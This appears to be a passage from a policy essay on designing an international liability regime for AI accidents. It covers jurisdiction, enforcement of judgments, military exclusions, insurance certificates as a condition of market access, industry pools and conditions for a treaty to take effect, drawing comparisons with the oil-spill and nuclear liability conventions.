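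The American government has shown little interest in binding rules. *'Under human control'* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that at the September summit Xi urged safeguards and Trump resisted curbs. A liability treaty would also normally need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's complaint that attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models points to one possible reason for the government to want a treaty. But a treaty that made Chinese developers liable would also make American developers liable, and they have much more to lose abroad.

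China supports safeguards but might not accept foreign claims against its companies. In shipping, it belongs to the 1992 Civil Liability Convention for oil spills but applies the accompanying Fund Convention only in Hong Kong. It may therefore find compulsory insurance easier to accept than a shared fund, though one treaty is weak evidence.

The EU looks like the most natural sponsor, but its technology commissioner considers the AI Act sufficient, and the Commission has withdrawn its AI liability proposal. When the EU ratified the Council of Europe treaty, it declared that it would use the AI Act to apply the treaty to companies. The EU resembles Austria in the nuclear debate because it has many potential victims and few developers to protect, so it has little reason to accept a low liability cap. Unlike Austria, it also has a market that the developers want to sell in.

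### Which court hears the case

An AI accident may have no obvious location. For example, a developer could train a model in California and run it on computers in Ireland for a user in Brazil who attacks a hospital in Kenya. The oil treaty's rule that victims sue where they suffered the damage is easier to apply than the nuclear rule that they sue where the accident happened, and it spares them a lawsuit abroad.

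A liability cap is harder to administer if victims sue in several countries. Under the oil treaty, the court that holds the shipowner's deposit decides how to divide it. An AI developer could choose such a court from a list approved by the treaty's members and name it in its insurance certificate. Tran points out that compensation standards differ between countries, so the treaty would also need common rules for valuing losses. Otherwise, victims from countries with generous courts would take a larger share of a limited fund.

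A victim who wins a judgment in a Kenyan court must then enforce it in the country where the developer has its assets. American courts often enforce foreign money judgments, mostly under state law, but can refuse if the foreign court had no jurisdiction over the company. A developer that never did business in Kenya would raise that defence. Chinese courts enforce a foreign judgment only under a treaty or through reciprocity. A convention's rules on jurisdiction and enforcement would settle whether the Kenyan court had jurisdiction and give Chinese courts a treaty under which to enforce its judgment.

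The duty to enforce foreign judgments may be the hardest clause for the United States and China to accept, since each country's courts would have to enforce the other's judgments against its own developers. An exception for unfair trials or public policy would reassure both governments, but either could use it to block almost any payment. A joint tribunal might work better. The United States and Iran created one in The Hague in 1981, even though they had no diplomatic relations, and $1 billion of Iranian money went into an account to pay awards to Americans. An AI tribunal could be limited to claims between members that refused to rely on each other's courts, leaving ordinary cases to national judges.

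### Armies and state agencies

Governments will not let foreign civil courts examine their weapons. The Council of Europe's AI treaty excludes national defence altogether and does not require members to apply it to activities that protect their national security. According to its explanatory report, the treaty still covers dual-use systems when they are used for other purposes.

The oil treaty similarly excludes warships and other state ships on non-commercial service, but a state whose ships carry cargo commercially must give up its immunity from suit. An AI convention could likewise exclude a model while an army or intelligence agency controls it, but cover the same model when the developer sells it to a bank. A state-owned developer selling to the public would have no immunity.

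A government could easily abuse the exclusion by declaring, after an accident, that a developer it favoured had been working on a defence project. The treaty should therefore require any government that invokes the exclusion to compensate foreign victims itself. If the government refused, it would at least owe the money under the treaty, and other members could use diplomacy to press for payment.

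An AI convention should limit the nuclear treaties' exception for armed conflict to open conflict, so that developers remain liable for harm from peacetime hacking by foreign states. If the exception covered any attack by a foreign state, victims of some of the most serious attacks would lose their claims, and they could seldom prove who the attacker was anyway.

### Insurance as the price of entry

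Member states could begin without the United States or China by requiring proof of financial security from any frontier developer that sells to their residents, as port states do with tankers. The United States never joined the oil conventions, but since the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 it has required ships above a certain size to prove they can pay for a spill before they use its ports. In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas suggest making market access depend on compliance with AI standards, and expect this to influence countries outside the treaty as well. Their proposal is aimed at risk management, but conditions on market access could also secure compensation.

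In the €3 billion example, requiring €500 million of cover from an insurer with assets in Europe would raise the victims' recovery from 13 to 30 per cent. A €2 billion bank guarantee held in Europe would raise it to 80 per cent. Insurers may not sell that much cover, but the richest developers could provide a guarantee from their own funds. The certificate would have to cover damage in the member states from any of the developer's models, wherever the user was. Otherwise it would not cover an attack launched from a country outside the treaty.

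AI has no ports, so cloud companies, app stores and business customers would have to do the checking, with fines for offering or buying an uncertified frontier model. Several groups could still get around the rule:

- a developer that sells nothing in the member states would need no certificate;
- a reseller could hide an uncertified model behind its own brand;
- individuals could disguise their location and buy from abroad;
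- a developer could buy a certificate from an insurer that would never pay.

A public register of certificates from approved insurers would deal with the last of these problems better than the oil regime does, because anyone could check the register instead of having to trust papers like those a ship carries.

Downloadable models are the biggest gap. Members could demand a certificate from any company that hosts such a model or sells services built on it, but not from a criminal who downloads the weights and runs them at home. If the original developer has no certificate and no assets in the member states, victims have nobody to collect from.

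A fund could fill part of this gap if the buyers of AI services in member states paid for it, as oil receivers do for oil spills. It wouldn't need the cooperation of the developer's home country. If customers in member states spent €100 billion a year on AI services, a €2 billion payment to victims would equal 2 per cent of that. But people who ran downloaded models on their own machines would pay nothing into the fund.

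### A small group of states

A group such as the EU, Britain, Canada and Japan could agree on one certificate and enforce each other's judgments. This would spare developers from following different rules in each country, and they would lose more business if they left the market. But it would add little protection for victims if the developer kept its money in the United States.

A group led by the United States could draw on much more money, but Villalobos and Maas warn that it might provoke countries that felt excluded into forming a rival treaty led by China. American developers would also object to paying into a pool while Chinese competitors did not. If six developers split a $12 billion loss equally, each would owe $2 billion, but if two were outside the treaty, the other four would owe $3 billion each. If the certificate required pool membership, any outside developer that wanted to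 sell in the group's markets would have to join.

Developers could try to avoid the treaty by training models through a subsidiary in a country that hasn't joined. The treaty can prevent this with a rule on common control, as the ARCH bill does. It can do much less about an independent foreign company that publishes its model weights for anyone to download and earns its money in its own country.

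### A protocol to a wider treaty

Under a framework convention, governments first agree on general duties and settle the details later in protocols. A liability protocol could be added to the Council of Europe's AI treaty, since the preamble of the *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy* (2024) foresees "further instruments" on specific issues. But it would fit poorly there, because the treaty concerns human rights and many AI disasters would mainly destroy property or income. Villalobos and Maas add that a country outside the original group can join only if the existing members agree unanimously. One member could therefore keep China out. China might not apply anyway. India, for example, has long declined to join the Council of Europe's cybercrime treaty, partly because it had no role in writing it.

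A new worldwide framework would avoid these problems but could take a long time to produce a liability protocol. The Kyoto Protocol took effect 11 years after its parent climate convention, and the Paris Agreement 22 years after. Delay isn't inevitable, since the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer took effect only four months after its own parent convention. But the Basel Convention on hazardous waste left liability to a later protocol, which has never taken effect.

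This route is the easiest for governments to evade, because they can join the framework, take credit for it and never ratify the protocol. Their developers would then owe foreign victims nothing new, whether they sold access to a model or published its weights. Villalobos and Maas propose listing the required protocols in the framework, perhaps with deadlines. That would help only if missing a deadline had consequences, such as losing the benefits that the framework's members share. Their hybrid design is safer, because it puts specific duties in the framework itself wherever governments already agree. One of these could be developers' duty to hold financial security.

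### Matching national laws

Countries could also pass similar statutes without signing a convention, for example by adapting the Future of Life Institute's ARCH bill. Several leading developers are headquartered in California, so a California statute could reach more of their assets than a treaty among dozens of other countries. The statute could also direct California courts to enforce judgments from countries with equivalent laws. Congress could override it, and developers would probably argue that it intruded on federal control of foreign policy.

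Matching national laws tend to diverge as legislatures amend them. A developer could move its headquarters and assets to a state with weaker rules, and a company that publishes model weights from a state without such a law could ignore the arrangement. National laws are still a sensible first step because they need no diplomacy, and similar statutes would make a later treaty much easier to write.

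### When the treaty should take effect

The conditions for entry into force determine who can delay the treaty and how much it can do once it begins.

| Condition | Reason for it | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both the United States and China ratify | The treaty reaches most developers' assets | Either country can block it forever |
| Any five states ratify | It starts quickly | The members may have no developers and too small a market to matter |
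| Members are home to developers with half of the world's frontier computing power | Members can enforce judgments and fill a pool | One country may hold a veto, and companies keep the figures secret |
| Members produce a fifth of the world's economic output | Developers cannot easily abandon the market | Other countries may see it as a European rule and refuse to join |
| Members deposit their ratifications on the same day | Nobody has to go first | The slowest parliament sets the date |

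A treaty could combine two of these conditions by starting in stages. Strict liability, certificates and the enforcement of judgments could begin once five states together producing a fifth of the world's output had ratified. The EU and Japan would probably reach that share, leaving only a few more ratifications to make up the number. The industry pool would start only once at least four frontier developers had to contribute, either because their home country had joined or they needed the certificate. If it started with two, each would have to pay $6 billion of a $12 billion loss.

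The second stage may never come. Victims would then have only the security and assets that developers kept in member states, so the treaty should require enough security to be useful without a pool. Requiring too much would keep smaller developers out of the market, which is another reason to vary the amount with the developer's size.
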